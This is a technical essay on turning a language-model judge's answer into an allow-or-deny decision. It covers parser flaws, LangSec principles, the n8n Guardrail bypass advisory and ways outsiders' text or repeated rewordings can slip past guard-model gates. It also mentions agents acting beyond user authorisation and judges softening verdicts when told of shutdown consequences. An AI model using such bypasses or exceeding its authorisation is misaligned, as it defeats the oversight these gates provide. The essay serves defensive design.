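# Reading a language model's verdict as an allow-or-deny signal: strict matching, denial by default and the parser as an attack surface

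## How a model's answer becomes an allow or a deny

A language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text that continues it. Many developers now use one as a gatekeeper. They give the model a message, a document or a proposed action and ask whether it is acceptable. A few lines of ordinary code then turn the model's answer into an allow or a deny.

A judge is a model that assesses a piece of text, called the judged text, and expresses a decision, called the verdict, in its answer. The verdict parser is the code that reads this answer and returns "allow" or "deny". Some judges are general chat models with suitable instructions, while others are guard models, trained for this one task. The parser is often the shortest part of the system, but the surrounding program acts only on the parser's result. If the judge writes that a message is not safe and the parser returns "allow",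 the program sends the message.

### Where programs rely on such verdicts

A judge can check the messages sent to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or both. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of current guard models, gives reasons for checking each. Checking incoming messages catches attempts to make the chatbot break its rules or to extract personal data, and blocking a message early saves the cost of running the main model. Checking replies catches harmful ones, including those that follow a harmless-looking request. Some products have only one of these checks.

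Judges also approve actions. An agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as run commands and edit files. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention. Auto mode therefore replaces the user with a judge for the riskier actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar system for the company's agent Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent handles requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted environment where Codex normally works. The reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact of the action.

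The last common use is grading. When researchers test a model on open-ended questions, no answer key covers every correct phrasing, so a second model marks the answers. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, works this way. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes the default setup, in which the judge writes "GRADE: C" (correct) or "GRADE: I" (incorrect) and a regular expression (a text search pattern) extracts the letter. A misread grade makes the test score wrong, and nobody may notice because it doesn't block anything.

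### One call, step by step

Suppose a company has an assistant that drafts email replies to its customers. Before a draft leaves the building, a judge checks it for other people's personal data. The judge's instructions are:

```
Below is a message that our company is about to send.
Answer UNSAFE if it contains personal data about anyone
other than the recipient. Otherwise answer SAFE.
Answer with one word.
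```

Message: {draft}
```

The model judges the draft reply, such as "Your parcel left our warehouse on Monday." The company's own assistant wrote the draft, but some of the text may come from an outsider, since replies often quote the customer's email.

The program puts the draft into the slot and sends everything to the judge as a single text. Real templates are longer but have the same structure. The template for Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, has slots for a list of forbidden categories and the conversation so far, followed by an instruction to assess only the last message. Tags mark where each part begins and ends. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* notes that these tags are normal text, not special symbols, so the instructions and the judged text are separate only to the extent that the model treats them as separate.

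The judge then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the loop repeats until the judge produces an end marker or reaches the program's limit. Nothing in this loop restricts the judge to SAFE or UNSAFE. The instructions above make those two words very probable openings, but the answer could also begin with "The" or "Based", or include a full stop after SAFE.

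Next, software turns the tokens back into characters and drops the control markers, leaving the answer text. With some models, this step also separates the reasoning from the result. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI, outputs its reasoning in one channel and its formatted decision in another.

A verdict parser can classify the model's answer as an allow, a deny or unreadable, which covers answers that are empty, cut off, contradictory or in the wrong format. Many parsers have only the first two outcomes. One example is a short sample program in Triton AI's *Safety and security*, developer documentation from the University of California San Diego. The judge has to return an object in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with a field called "violation" set to 0 or 1. If the field equals the number 1, the program prints that it has blocked the request,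 and for any other value it prints "Allowed". A judge that wrote the 1 in quotation marks, as text, would therefore let the request through. The accept set, meaning all the answers that a parser turns into an allow, is larger than the single object the developer had in mind. Triton AI tells developers to check the format themselves and to define what happens when the output is invalid or missing, but the sample does neither.

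In the last step, the company's program automatically sends the email or holds it back, depending on the parsed result. In NeMo Guardrails, a library that adds such checks to chatbots, that result is either true or false. If it is false, the chatbot gives a stock refusal and the program stops processing the message, as NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes.

### What guard models write

Models don't share a common answer format. Llama Guard 4 has the simplest format among the better-known models. Its first line reads "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists codes for the violated categories, such as "S1,S2".

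WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), writes three labelled lines. AI2's *Model Card for WildGuard* has an example in which a user asks how to rob a bank and the assistant declines. The answer is:

```
Harmful request: yes
Response refusal: yes
Harmful response: no
```

Turning the model's three lines into one decision requires a rule that the model does not supply. Mozilla.ai has written one for any-guardrail, its library that gives many guard models the same interface. The rule, given on the library's *WildGuard* documentation page, is to deny if either the request or the response is harmful, regardless of the refusal line. The bank example is therefore a deny, even though the assistant behaved well. A developer who only wanted to screen replies would need a different rule.

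With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer chooses the output format. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* offers a single character (0 for no violation, 1 for a violation), a JSON object with the number of the violated rule, or a longer object that also includes a confidence level and a short rationale. The any-guardrail library instead adds an instruction to the developer's policy so that the model's reply ends with VIOLATION or SAFE, according to the library's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*. A parser written for that closing word would fail on the same model in a different setup.

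IBM's Granite Guardian guard models put "yes" or "no" between a pair of score tags, preceded by a reasoning trace if the developer turns that on. One of NVIDIA's guard models returns JSON with separate fields for the user's message and the reply, and includes the reply field only when there is a reply to judge. Anyone comparing such models has to write a parser for each format. Artificial Analysis did this for a test of 7,232 prompts, converting every native answer to "safe" or "unsafe", so its published scores measure each model and its parser together.

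### False allows and false denials

A gate of this kind can go wrong in two directions. A false allow lets through something that the gate should have stopped. A false denial stops something that it should have let through. The corresponding rates have different denominators:

- false-allow rate = false allows ÷ all judged texts that deserved a deny
- false-denial rate = false denials ÷ all judged texts that deserved an allow

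Anthropic has published the false-allow and false-deny rates for auto mode, which it calls the false-negative and false-positive rates. The judge there works in two stages. A fast first stage answers with a single token, and a slower second stage reasons about the action only if the first stage flags it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the false-allow rate, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised.

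That 17% amounts to about nine of 52 actions, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the figure is rough. The two error rates also apply to different numbers of actions. If 50 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, these rates produce eight or nine false allows and about 40 false denials, even though the false-allow rate is about forty times higher. False denials do little harm in this product because the agent usually tries another route, but they would do serious harm in a service where each one turns away a customer.

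False-denial rates also depend heavily on the texts in the test, so a single error rate for a guard model is not very informative. In the any-guardrail benchmarks, *WildGuard* has a false-denial rate of 1.2% on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain words common in harmful ones, and 79% on OR-Bench, another test of over-blocking.

A wrong allow or a wrong deny can come from the judge or the parser, and the remedy depends on which. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. No parser can fix that, because the verdict itself was wrong. A parser can also misread a correct verdict. If the judge writes "This is not safe to send" about an email and the parser only looks for the word "safe", the email is sent. Better parsing code would prevent this error.

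### What "yes" means

Developers often use "yes" and "no" as verdict words because they are short and every model can use them. Whether "yes" means allow or deny depends on how the question is phrased, which sometimes varies within one library. In the input check of NeMo Guardrails, "yes" means the program should block the user's message. In the fact check described in NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, "yes" means the evidence supports the chatbot's reply, so the reply may go out.

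| Judge and question | A "yes" leads to |
|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, input check: should this message be blocked? | deny |
| NeMo Guardrails, fact check: does the evidence support this reply? | allow |
| Claude Code auto mode, first stage: block this action? | deny |
| WildGuard, second line: is this reply a refusal? | neither, under Mozilla.ai's rule |
| Granite Guardian: does this text meet the criterion? | whichever the criterion's wording implies |

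The last row is the riskiest because the developer writes the criterion. The any-guardrail wrapper for the model, *GraniteGuardian*, always treats "yes" as a violation, and its documentation tells developers to phrase their criteria to match. If a developer enters "the message is polite", the gate blocks polite messages and sends rude ones. The same problem can occur with a ready-made parser in NeMo Guardrails, which reads "yes" as unsafe and "no" as safe. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* tells developers to change that logic if they use the parser with a different prompt.

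Unlike ordinary inaccuracy, this kind of mistake gets worse as the judge improves. If the parser has the meaning backwards, a judge that is right 95% of the time yields decisions that are wrong 95% of the time. A handful of test messages will expose the mistake. In the email example, the words SAFE and UNSAFE avoid it because each names the verdict itself and keeps its meaning when someone rewrites the question above it. Their weakness is that UNSAFE contains SAFE.

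### Where bad answers come from

Much of the trouble comes from ordinary variation in wording. The judge of the outgoing email may write "Safe.", or "SAFE, no personal data found", or "I see no problem with this message." All three express the verdict that the company asked for, but none is exactly the word SAFE. General chat models are more likely to vary this way because they have not been trained on one fixed answer format. NVIDIA says that its self-checks depend strongly on how well the model follows the prompt, and recommends a purpose-built guard model where it does not follow it well. OpenAI advises developers to state the exact output they want near both the top and the bottom of the policy. IBM restricts Granite Guardian to its prescribed yes-or-no template and warns that using it any other way may produce unexpected output. These measures make odd answers rarer but do not guarantee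 that the next answer will have the right form.

A technical failure can leave no verdict to read, for example when the connection drops or the provider returns an error. Models that reason before they answer can also use up the token limit while still reasoning and return an empty answer. NVIDIA applies a limit of 1,024 tokens when the developer sets none, and uses 2,048 in its example for reasoning models.

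Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, when the test framework Inspect cannot parse a grade, it leaves the answer unscored, notes that the grader failed and does not retry automatically. The email gate must still decide, because the message is either sent or held. Mozilla.ai's wrappers for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard fail closed, which means that they deny when they find no verdict. According to *Llama Guard*, Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3 denies if the generated text contains "unsafe" and allows otherwise, a rule that, taken literally, allows an empty answer.

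Anyone who can write part of the judged text can try to influence the answer, because the judge receives that text together with its instructions. A customer whose email is quoted in the company's reply could include a sentence addressed to the judge, or text that the judge is likely to repeat in its explanation. Artificial Analysis added a line to its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard telling the model never to follow instructions inside the message. Anthropic's auto mode goes further and shows the judge only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's own prose, which might persuade the judge that an action is fine, and the output of the agent's tools, where hostile web pages and files would appear. This makes the judge less accurate in some cases. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked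 up the job's identifier or made it up.

A developer can measure in advance how often stray wording and dropped connections occur. That rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker can submit one text after another and keep the phrasing that gets through.

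## Why the code that reads the answer can be attacked

An attacker's wording can succeed without persuading the judge if the verdict parser misreads the judge's objection. Security researchers studied parsers that misread their input long before anyone used language models as judges. One school of this research, language-theoretic security (LangSec), has a general account of why parsers fail and how to write better ones.

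### The LangSec argument

Most code relies on conditions that it does not check. A function that copies a message, for example, assumes that the message is as long as its header claims. Checking every assumption on every line would be too slow, so the parser has to check them once, when the input arrives. Bratus, Patterson and Shubina (2015) explain the danger in *The Bugs We Have to Kill* using the notation of program proofs. P {Q} R means that if condition P holds before code Q runs, then R holds afterwards. When the parser accepts a bad input, Q runs under a different condition, P′, that the proof does not cover. An attacker who can work out what Q does under P′ can steer the program, even if its code has been proved correct.

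Their remedy is to define the set of valid input strings, called a "language". The developer then writes the simplest program that recognises this set and drops everything else. A regular expression is enough for simple formats if the developer anchors it at both ends, so that it has to match the whole input. The parser then replaces the string with an object of a definite type, and later code never touches the raw text. In the email example, the parser would turn the string SAFE into the value "allow".

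Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, came from skipping this step. A client could send a message whose header overstated its length. Momot, Bratus and colleagues point out in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* that such a message is not in the protocol's language. OpenSSL processed it anyway, which let attackers read sensitive memory.

The same researchers reviewed the 47 publicly recorded OpenSSL vulnerabilities from January 2015 to June 2016 and estimate that LangSec practices would have prevented 35 of them. They attribute 13 of the 35 to checks scattered through the processing code and 11 to attempts to process invalid input. The other 12 vulnerabilities mostly concerned cryptography or operations running in parallel. The researchers classified the bugs themselves, using their own theory, and judging whether a different design would have prevented a particular bug takes some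 guesswork. The result is therefore stronger evidence that most of the bugs were preventable than that exactly 35 were.

LangSec reverses the old internet engineering rule of being liberal in what one accepts. A liberal parser repairs faulty input, for example by cutting out an illegal part or adding a missing end marker. Momot and colleagues want the parser to reject such input, because attackers can use the repair to turn harmless-looking input into harmful input. If a program must support a client that sends slightly wrong input, they would rather add that variant to the specification, where reviewers can see it. Similarly, a developer whose judge regularly adds a full stop could list "SAFE." as a second accepted answer instead of loosening the match for every answer.

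Most verdict parsers are written in languages such as Python or JavaScript, where, unlike in C, faulty code that tries to read past the end of a message fails predictably. Wallach (2025), in *Parsers*, a talk at a LangSec workshop, accepts that such languages would have prevented Heartbleed. He argues that a buggy parser is still dangerous in them, because programs base security decisions on what parsers return. This argument applies fully to a verdict parser, whose only product is a security decision.

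### Seven weaknesses, applied to verdicts

Momot and colleagues sort parser flaws into seven types. They had file formats and network protocols in mind, so for each type the right-hand column below adds a matching flaw in code that reads a judge's answer.

| Weakness | Meaning | Counterpart in a verdict parser |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | checks scattered through code that already acts on the input | several searches for verdict words in different places, each catching some answers |
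| Non-minimalist code | more computing power than the format needs | a second language model that interprets the first one's answer |
| Overly complex language | a format too rich for anyone to verify its parser | a verdict in free English |
| Differing interpretations | two components read the same input differently | separate parsers in the test suite and the live gate |
| Incomplete specification | no rule for some cases | no rule for an empty answer |
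| Overloaded field | one field with several uses | one stretch of text for both the verdict and its reasons |
| Permissive processing | carrying on with invalid input | an allow for every answer that is not a recognised deny |

A well-known set of Android bugs arose because the code that verified an app's signature and the code that installed the app read the same package differently. A phone could therefore verify one set of contents and install another. Part of the fix was to use the same parser for both jobs. With verdicts, the likely damage is less severe. If a team tests its judge with one parser and deploys it with another, it hasn't measured the error rates of the system it deployed.

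NTP, the protocol that computers use to set their clocks, had a vulnerability because one field served two purposes. The field named the cryptographic key for checking a message, but a special value in it meant that no check was necessary. The sender fills in the field, so any attacker could choose that value and avoid the check. Momot and colleagues advise against using special values to signal that something is absent. The Triton AI sample program has a related weakness because it treats a missing "violation" field as a clean verdict.

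### How far this carries over to text written by a model

In a classic parser attack, the attacker sends the exact bytes that the parser reads. Someone attacking a verdict parser writes only the text being judged, and the judge model writes the answer that the parser reads. The attacker therefore has only partial, unreliable control over the parser's input, and an attempt that works once may fail the next time. The weakness is also easier to overlook, because the answer comes from the company's own model and a developer may treat it as internal data, even though some of its wording can come from an outsider.

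The possible damage is smaller too. In the attacks that worried Bratus and colleagues, a crafted input could make a program run almost any computation. A few string comparisons can return only allow, deny or "unreadable", so the worst result is a wrong allow. The harm then depends on the action being allowed, which might be sending a rude email or deleting a database.

In one respect, the LangSec recipe suits verdicts better than the formats it was devised for, because the developer of a gate chooses the language of verdicts and can limit it to two words. Recognising such a language completely takes about one line of code. The PDF standard, by contrast, runs to 984 pages, and according to Wallach a single DARPA programme found more than 100 ambiguities in it. But while the maker of a faulty network client can repair it, a developer can only make a judge's stray answers rarer, so every strict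 gate will sometimes reject an answer that a person would have understood.

LangSec also guarantees only the form of an input. Wallach illustrates this with Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. Likewise, a model's answer of SAFE is well formed whether or not the message is safe.

The judge's own input is harder to protect. Judged text is ordinary prose, documents or commands, and no grammar can separate the honest ones from the manipulative ones. Bratus and colleagues warn that "any sufficiently complex input format is indistinguishable from bytecode", meaning that a crafted input can work like a program on the software that reads it. A prompt that mixes instructions with a stranger's text fits this description well. The researchers would usually advise simplifying the format, but a gate for emails has to read emails as people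 write them. The LangSec recipe therefore protects the step from the judge's answer to the decision, but does little for the earlier step, where the judged text can mislead the judge in ways no parser can fix.

### The accept set and two sources of false allows

A parser's accept set is the set of answers it turns into an allow, and a looser parser has a larger one. If the email gate allows only the exact word SAFE, its accept set has one member. If it instead denies only the exact word UNSAFE, it allows every other text, including an empty answer, an error message from the provider, and a paragraph arguing against sending the email. Both versions handle SAFE and UNSAFE identically, so a quick trial in which the judge returns only those two words won't reveal the difference.

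The number of members matters less than how often the judge produces them. Given a judged text x, the judge has some probability p(a | x) of writing each possible answer a. If x deserves a deny, the chance of a false allow is the sum of these probabilities over the accept set A:

P(false allow | x) = Σ p(a | x), over all a in A

A string that the judge never writes adds nothing to this sum until somebody finds a judged text that makes the judge write it.

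The sum mixes two quite different failures. In a judgement error, the judge means allow, so a careful human reader would also take its answer as approval. In a reading error, the answer means deny, or means nothing at all, and the parser allows the text anyway. Let j be the probability of a judgement error, and r the share of all other answers that the parser wrongly allows. Then, for texts that deserve a deny:

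P(false allow) = j + (1 − j) × r

The formula assumes that the parser allows every answer that means allow. A strict parser would deny a few oddly worded approvals, so its true figure would be slightly lower.

As an invented example, suppose that a gate receives 10,000 texts that should all be denied. The judge wrongly approves 3% of them, or 300. The parser misreads 2% of the remaining 9,700 denials as approvals, or 194. The gate therefore lets through 494 texts, and the parser causes almost two fifths of these failures. The table compares the developer's possible responses.

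| Gate | Judgement errors | Reading errors | False allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 194 | 494 |
| Judge with half the error rate | 150 | 197 | 347 |
| Parser that misreads nothing | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Both improvements | 150 | 0 | 150 |

Replacing the parser prevents 194 false allows, while halving the judge's error rate prevents 147 and might require a larger model or another round of training. The better judge also causes three more reading errors, because it passes more correct denials to a parser that misreads some of them. As judges improve, a fixed rate of reading errors accounts for a growing share of all errors.

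An attacker can also raise r, the share of denials that the parser misreads as allow. If the attacker found a type of text for which the parser misreads half the denials, the original gate would allow 5,150 of 10,000 such texts, made up of the 300 that the model allows and 4,850 of the 9,700 that it denies. If the accept set contains only SAFE, r is zero for any judged text, because SAFE always means allow.

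An attacker can still get past the judge by trying many times. If 50 rewordings of one text each have the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 92% against the original gate and 78% against the gate with the perfect parser. Real attempts are not independent, so the exact figures mean little, but a strict parser alone clearly doesn't stop a patient attacker.

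### How an outsider's words reach the parser

Developers often ask a judge to give reasons, and it tends to quote the text it is judging when it does. If it objects to a draft email, it may repeat the offending sentence, which may come from a customer's message included in the draft. The customer's words are then part of the judge's answer, and a parser that searches the whole answer for a verdict cannot distinguish them from the judge's own.

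The parser can wrongly return an allow even when the judge reaches the right verdict and quotes its evidence accurately. This can also happen without an attacker, since a customer may use the verdict word in its everyday sense. A summary repeats less of the original wording than a quotation does, but it often keeps individual words.

Web developers call this pattern injection. Text from a form ends up inside a database command, and the database runs part of that text. Wallach suggests viewing such attacks as attacks on parsers. That view also fits a model's answer that quotes the text it judged, because a stranger's data appears where the program should find a control word.

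The best protection is to keep the verdict separate from any other text and base the decision only on the verdict. With a one-word answer, the whole answer is the verdict. If the developer also wants reasons, the reasons need their own field. An example in the documentation of Temporal, a platform for running multi-step programs, does this by forcing the model to submit its classification through a single tool call with a set structure. Ordinary code then applies fixed rules to the result.

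Separate fields help only if quoted text cannot imitate them. Labelled lines like WildGuard's give weak protection because a quotation could contain a line that looks like a label. JSON marks where each piece of text begins and ends, but Wallach notes that it leaves open how to handle a repeated field. One library might keep the first value and another the last. A verdict parser can avoid this ambiguity by treating a repeated field as unreadable.

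Developers should also separate data from instructions in the judge's prompt. The template can put all judged text in one place, between markers that an outsider cannot guess, such as a new random string for each call. An outsider then has no practical way to fake the end of the judged text and add instructions after it. The model may still follow requests between the markers. Anthropic's auto mode avoids this risk for some text by withholding it from the judge.

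The judge's written reason stays untrustworthy even after the program has read the verdict correctly. Programs store reasons in logs, show them to reviewers, or return them to an agent so that it can try another approach. Each of these destinations can bring the outsider's words back into play:

- A browser may run code hidden in a reason unless the page displays it strictly as text.
- A second model that receives the reason may follow an instruction in it.
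- A monitoring script that counts denials by searching the reasons has the same flaw that the developer has just removed from the gate.

Some decisions don't need a model's verdict. Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models, can combine fixed rules with a model's evaluation. By default, it skips the model when the rules have already blocked a message, so no answer, however the parser reads it, can reverse the denial.

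### The n8n Guardrail advisory

A vulnerability from February 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell from public information which part of a gate failed. n8n is a platform where users build automated workflows from blocks called nodes. n8n's documentation page *Guardrails* describes a node that checks text before it goes to a model or after it comes back. For checks such as detecting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), the node uses a language model as the judge. The node compares the judge's confidence that the text is a violation with a threshold between 0 and 1, and any violation sends the text down the workflow's "Fail" branch. A system message, which users can edit, instructs the judge to apply the thresholds and to answer in JSON that fits a schema, which defines the permitted fields and values.

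Changing the threshold also changes the accept set, and the setting is easy to get wrong. n8n describes a higher jailbreak threshold as stricter, but defines the threshold as the confidence needed to flag a text. By that definition, a user who raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 to block more texts will also let through those that score between the two values.

OSV's *n8n has a Guardrail Node Bypass* (2026), a 26 February entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that an end user of a workflow with the Guardrail node could craft an input that bypasses "the default guardrail instructions". All n8n versions before 2.10.0 are vulnerable. The entry gives two severity scores, 3.7 out of 10 (low) and 6.3 (medium), from an older and a newer version of the same scoring system. Both are based on an attack that needs no special privileges and can do limited harm. The entry advises administrators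 who cannot upgrade to restrict access to trusted users and review what a bypass would mean for their own workflows, although these steps do not fully remove the risk.

GitLab's copy of the advisory, *n8n has a Guardrail Node Bypass* (2026), identifies the code change that fixed the flaw. n8n (2026) lists the same change under the heading "Improve Guardrails validation" in its release notes of 23 February, three days before the advisory.

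These documents suggest that the fault was in the prompt, since the judge reads the "default guardrail instructions", but they leave open whether the parser was also at fault. "Validation" could mean checking the judge's JSON against the schema, which would be a change to the parser, but n8n also uses "validate" for everything the node does to check a user's text. The official classification is no more precise. OSV's entry lists "improper input validation" and "protection mechanism failure", while NVD's *CVE-2026-56349 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of 15 July, lists only "improper input validation". Momot and colleagues had complained years earlier that this category could hardly be more general.

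*n8n Guardrail Bypass* (CVE Reports, 2026) is the only account that attributes the bypass to both the prompt and the parser. It describes weak separation between the instructions and the user's text, and schema validation that was too permissive. However, it is a third-party summary that gives the code change a different title from the one in n8n's release notes, and its severity score of 6.5 matches neither of the scores in the advisory. A fault in the prompt is therefore likely, while a fault in the parser is plausible but supported only by this weak source.

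CVE Reports recommends strict schema validation, which would address only reading errors. For separators, it suggests either choosing ones that are unlikely to occur in a user's text or deleting them from that text. Rejecting the text outright would fit LangSec better, because deletion is another repair that an attacker can plan for. CVE Reports also tells users to audit any guardrail prompts they wrote themselves. That is sensible whatever the cause was, because a better default prompt doesn't protect a workflow whose owner has replaced it.

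## Searching the answer for keywords

Substring matching searches the judge's answer for a sequence of characters, such as "safe", and finds it anywhere, even inside another word. Stray full stops and added remarks don't prevent a match, but the parser also ignores the surrounding text, which may reverse the meaning.

### Short answers that a search misreads

The table below compares three parsers for the email gate. All three treat capital and small letters alike.

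- Parser A allows the message if the answer contains "safe" and otherwise denies it.
- Parser B denies if the answer contains "unsafe". If not, it allows on "safe" and denies everything else.
- Parser C denies if the answer contains "unsafe" and allows everything else, the same rule as in Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3.

| Judge's answer | Right decision | Parser A | Parser B | Parser C |
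|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| UNSAFE | deny | allow (wrong) | deny | deny |
| Not safe. | deny | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) |
| Safe once you delete the phone number. | deny | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) |
| Safe. I found nothing unsafe. | allow | allow | deny (wrong) | deny (wrong) |
| No es seguro. (Spanish: "It is not safe.") | deny | deny | deny | allow (wrong) |
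| It contains a home address. | deny | deny | deny | allow (wrong) |

Parser A allows "UNSAFE" because the word contains "safe". A single test with a bad message would expose the mistake, but a developer who tries only harmless messages won't notice it. Many pairs of verdict words have this problem because English often forms negatives with a prefix. "Incorrect" contains "correct" and "invalid" contains "valid", so a careless search errs towards allowing.

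A search for "harmful" also finds "unharmful", which causes a false denial instead of a false approval. One parser in NeMo Guardrails has to distinguish these two values. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* reference page, it extracts the value of a named field and returns "harmful" if it can't. A developer who can choose the labels can avoid the problem with a pair such as ALLOW and BLOCK, where neither word contains the other.

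Very short labels also turn up inside unrelated words. "Know", "another", "cannot" and "diagnosis" all contain "no", and "eyes" and "yesterday" contain "yes". Whole-word matching, which counts a word only where it stands alone, prevents these false matches and also separates "safe" from "unsafe". It does not fix the remaining failures in the table.

All three parsers read "Not safe." as approval. The developer could add "not safe" to the phrases that cause a deny, and then "isn't safe", "hardly safe" and "far from safe", but the negation can also be far from the word "safe", as in "I do not believe that this message, in its present form, is safe." The added phrases would also make the parser deny messages that the model approved, for example with the verdict "I see nothing here that is not safe".

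A keyword search also misreads hedged answers because it drops their conditions. "Safe once you delete the phone number" approves only an edited message, but the gate cannot delete the number, so it sends the draft with the number still in it. The parser also drops the qualifiers in "probably safe" and "safe for internal use". The developer can help by telling the judge to answer UNSAFE whenever its approval depends on a change.

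An answer may contain both labels for quite innocent reasons. The judge may repeat the question, quote the message or consider both possibilities before it decides. Parser B denies in all these cases, at the price of some false denials. Other parsers go by position:

- Taking the first label works when the verdict comes before the reasons. It fails on "This looks safe at first, but the signature gives a private number, so UNSAFE."
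- Taking the last label reads that answer correctly, but fails on "UNSAFE. Without the number it would be safe."

A positional rule is only as reliable as the judge's habit of putting the verdict in the same place every time.

The judge may also answer in the language of the message it is judging, especially if the message is long and the instructions are short. Parsers A and B deny the Spanish answer in the table only because they find nothing they recognise, so they would also deny "Es seguro" ("It is safe").

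### The keyword rules in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails has a ready-made keyword parser, `is_content_safe`, for use with content safety prompts. NVIDIA documents three rules for it:

- An answer that contains "safe" counts as safe.
- An answer that contains "unsafe" or "yes" counts as unsafe.
- An answer that contains "no" counts as safe.

These rules overlap, and the documentation does not specify the order in which the code applies them or whether "contains" includes parts of words. If the code applied them from top to bottom as plain substring searches, even the answer "unsafe" would count as safe, so it presumably does something else. The next table applies the rules by hand in three ways to illustrate how much the missing details matter. It does not report the behaviour of any version of the library.

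| Judge's answer | Right decision | Order as listed | "Unsafe" and "yes" first | The same, whole words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | deny | allow (wrong) | deny | deny |
| Yes. This is not safe for children. | deny | allow (wrong) | deny | deny |
| No. It asks how eyes adapt to the dark. | allow | deny (wrong) | deny (wrong) | allow |
| No. Nothing here is unsafe. | allow | allow | deny (wrong) | deny (wrong) |
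| I cannot help with that. | deny | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | no match |
| No es seguro. | deny | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) |

A general chat model may respond to the worst messages with "I cannot help with that", even when its only task is to judge them. If the parser finds "no" inside "cannot", the gate allows those messages. A developer who relies on `is_content_safe` should test the installed version with strings like this one, and again after each update.

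How often such answers occur depends on the prompt. The library's simple self-check prompt for input asks whether the user's message would make a model break moderation policies and requests a yes or no. A longer version lists ten reasons to block a message, including abusive language, attempts to see the system prompt and garbled text, and tells the judge to answer "yes" to block and "no" to allow. A judge that follows either prompt gives the parser one word to read. NVIDIA calls these prompts a starting point and advises developers to evaluate and adapt them before production use.

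The example prompt for content safety checks gives Google's guard model ShieldGemma four rules and asks whether the user's message violates them. The model must first answer "Yes" or "No" and then explain its decision step by step. NVIDIA pairs this prompt with `is_content_safe`, so the parser has to search the explanation as well as the verdict. All four rule titles begin with "No", as in "No Harassment". Whole-word matching does not help, because a valid answer such as "Yes. The message breaks the rule 'No Harassment'" contains both verdict words as whole words.

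Another problem is that the verdict comes before the reasoning, even though the steps are requested in the prompt to help the model answer correctly. If the reasoning leads to a different conclusion, the answer contradicts itself.

An earlier version of NVIDIA's library avoided most of this trouble by limiting the judge to three tokens by default, which leaves room for "Yes" but not for an explanation. The default is now 1,024 tokens, which suits models that reason before they answer. But the longer limit also lets an ordinary model's explanation reach the keyword search, which can change the resulting decision.

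### Turning the result around for fact checking

In the library's fact check, "yes" is the favourable answer. To reuse `is_content_safe`, which reads "yes" as unsafe, the library inverts the result:

| Judge's answer | Parser returns | Score after inversion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | False (unsafe) | 1.0 | the evidence supports the reply |
| no | True (safe) | 0.0 | the evidence does not support it |

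NVIDIA's note on this step reverses the values. It describes False as safe (score 0.0) and True as unsafe (score 1.0), although the same page defines the return value as True for safe. A developer who copied the note into a new check would reject supported replies and accept unsupported ones.

The inversion has a less visible effect on answers without a verdict. In the input and output checks, the default parser treats an empty answer as unsafe, so the program blocks the message. In the fact check, inversion turns "unsafe" into "supported by the evidence", so an empty answer would let the chatbot's reply through. NVIDIA prevents this by making the fact check return 0.0 for empty output, but the documented exception covers only that case. An answer such as "Unclear." also contains none of the keywords, so developers should test how the fact check handles it.

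Other libraries give "yes" and "no" the opposite meanings. In Databricks' *Safety judge & scorer*, the function `is_safe` returns "yes" for "I am a happy person." and "no" for instructions on making harmful substances. NeMo's parser would reverse every decision if a team passed it these values. Databricks returns the verdict and the explanation as separate values, so no keyword search is necessary.

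### Parsers with several fallbacks

When a search misses some answers, developers often add more rules to catch them. The result is a cascade, a list of rules that the code tries in order until one yields a verdict. Researchers have a good reason to build cascades, because dropping every oddly worded answer would lose data, and the lost answers might differ from the rest.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a four-stage cascade. The study tested whether judges become more lenient when they learn the consequences of their verdicts, such as the retraining or shutdown of the model under assessment. Three judges each assessed 1,520 responses under four versions of the system prompt, for a total of 18,240 verdicts. The prompt asked for a line with SAFE or UNSAFE, a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason.

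| Stage | What it repairs | Wrong readings it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Search the verdict line for UNSAFE, then for SAFE | "UNSAFE" no longer counts as SAFE | "not safe" counts as SAFE |
| Look for phrases such as "not safe", "is unsafe" and "deemed safe" | reads verdicts in ordinary sentences | a quotation that contains one of the phrases |
| Use the score: 1 or 2 means UNSAFE, 4 or 5 means SAFE | reads answers with a number but no verdict word | a score that measures something other than safety |
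| Ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify the answer | reads whatever is left | any text that the second model takes for approval |

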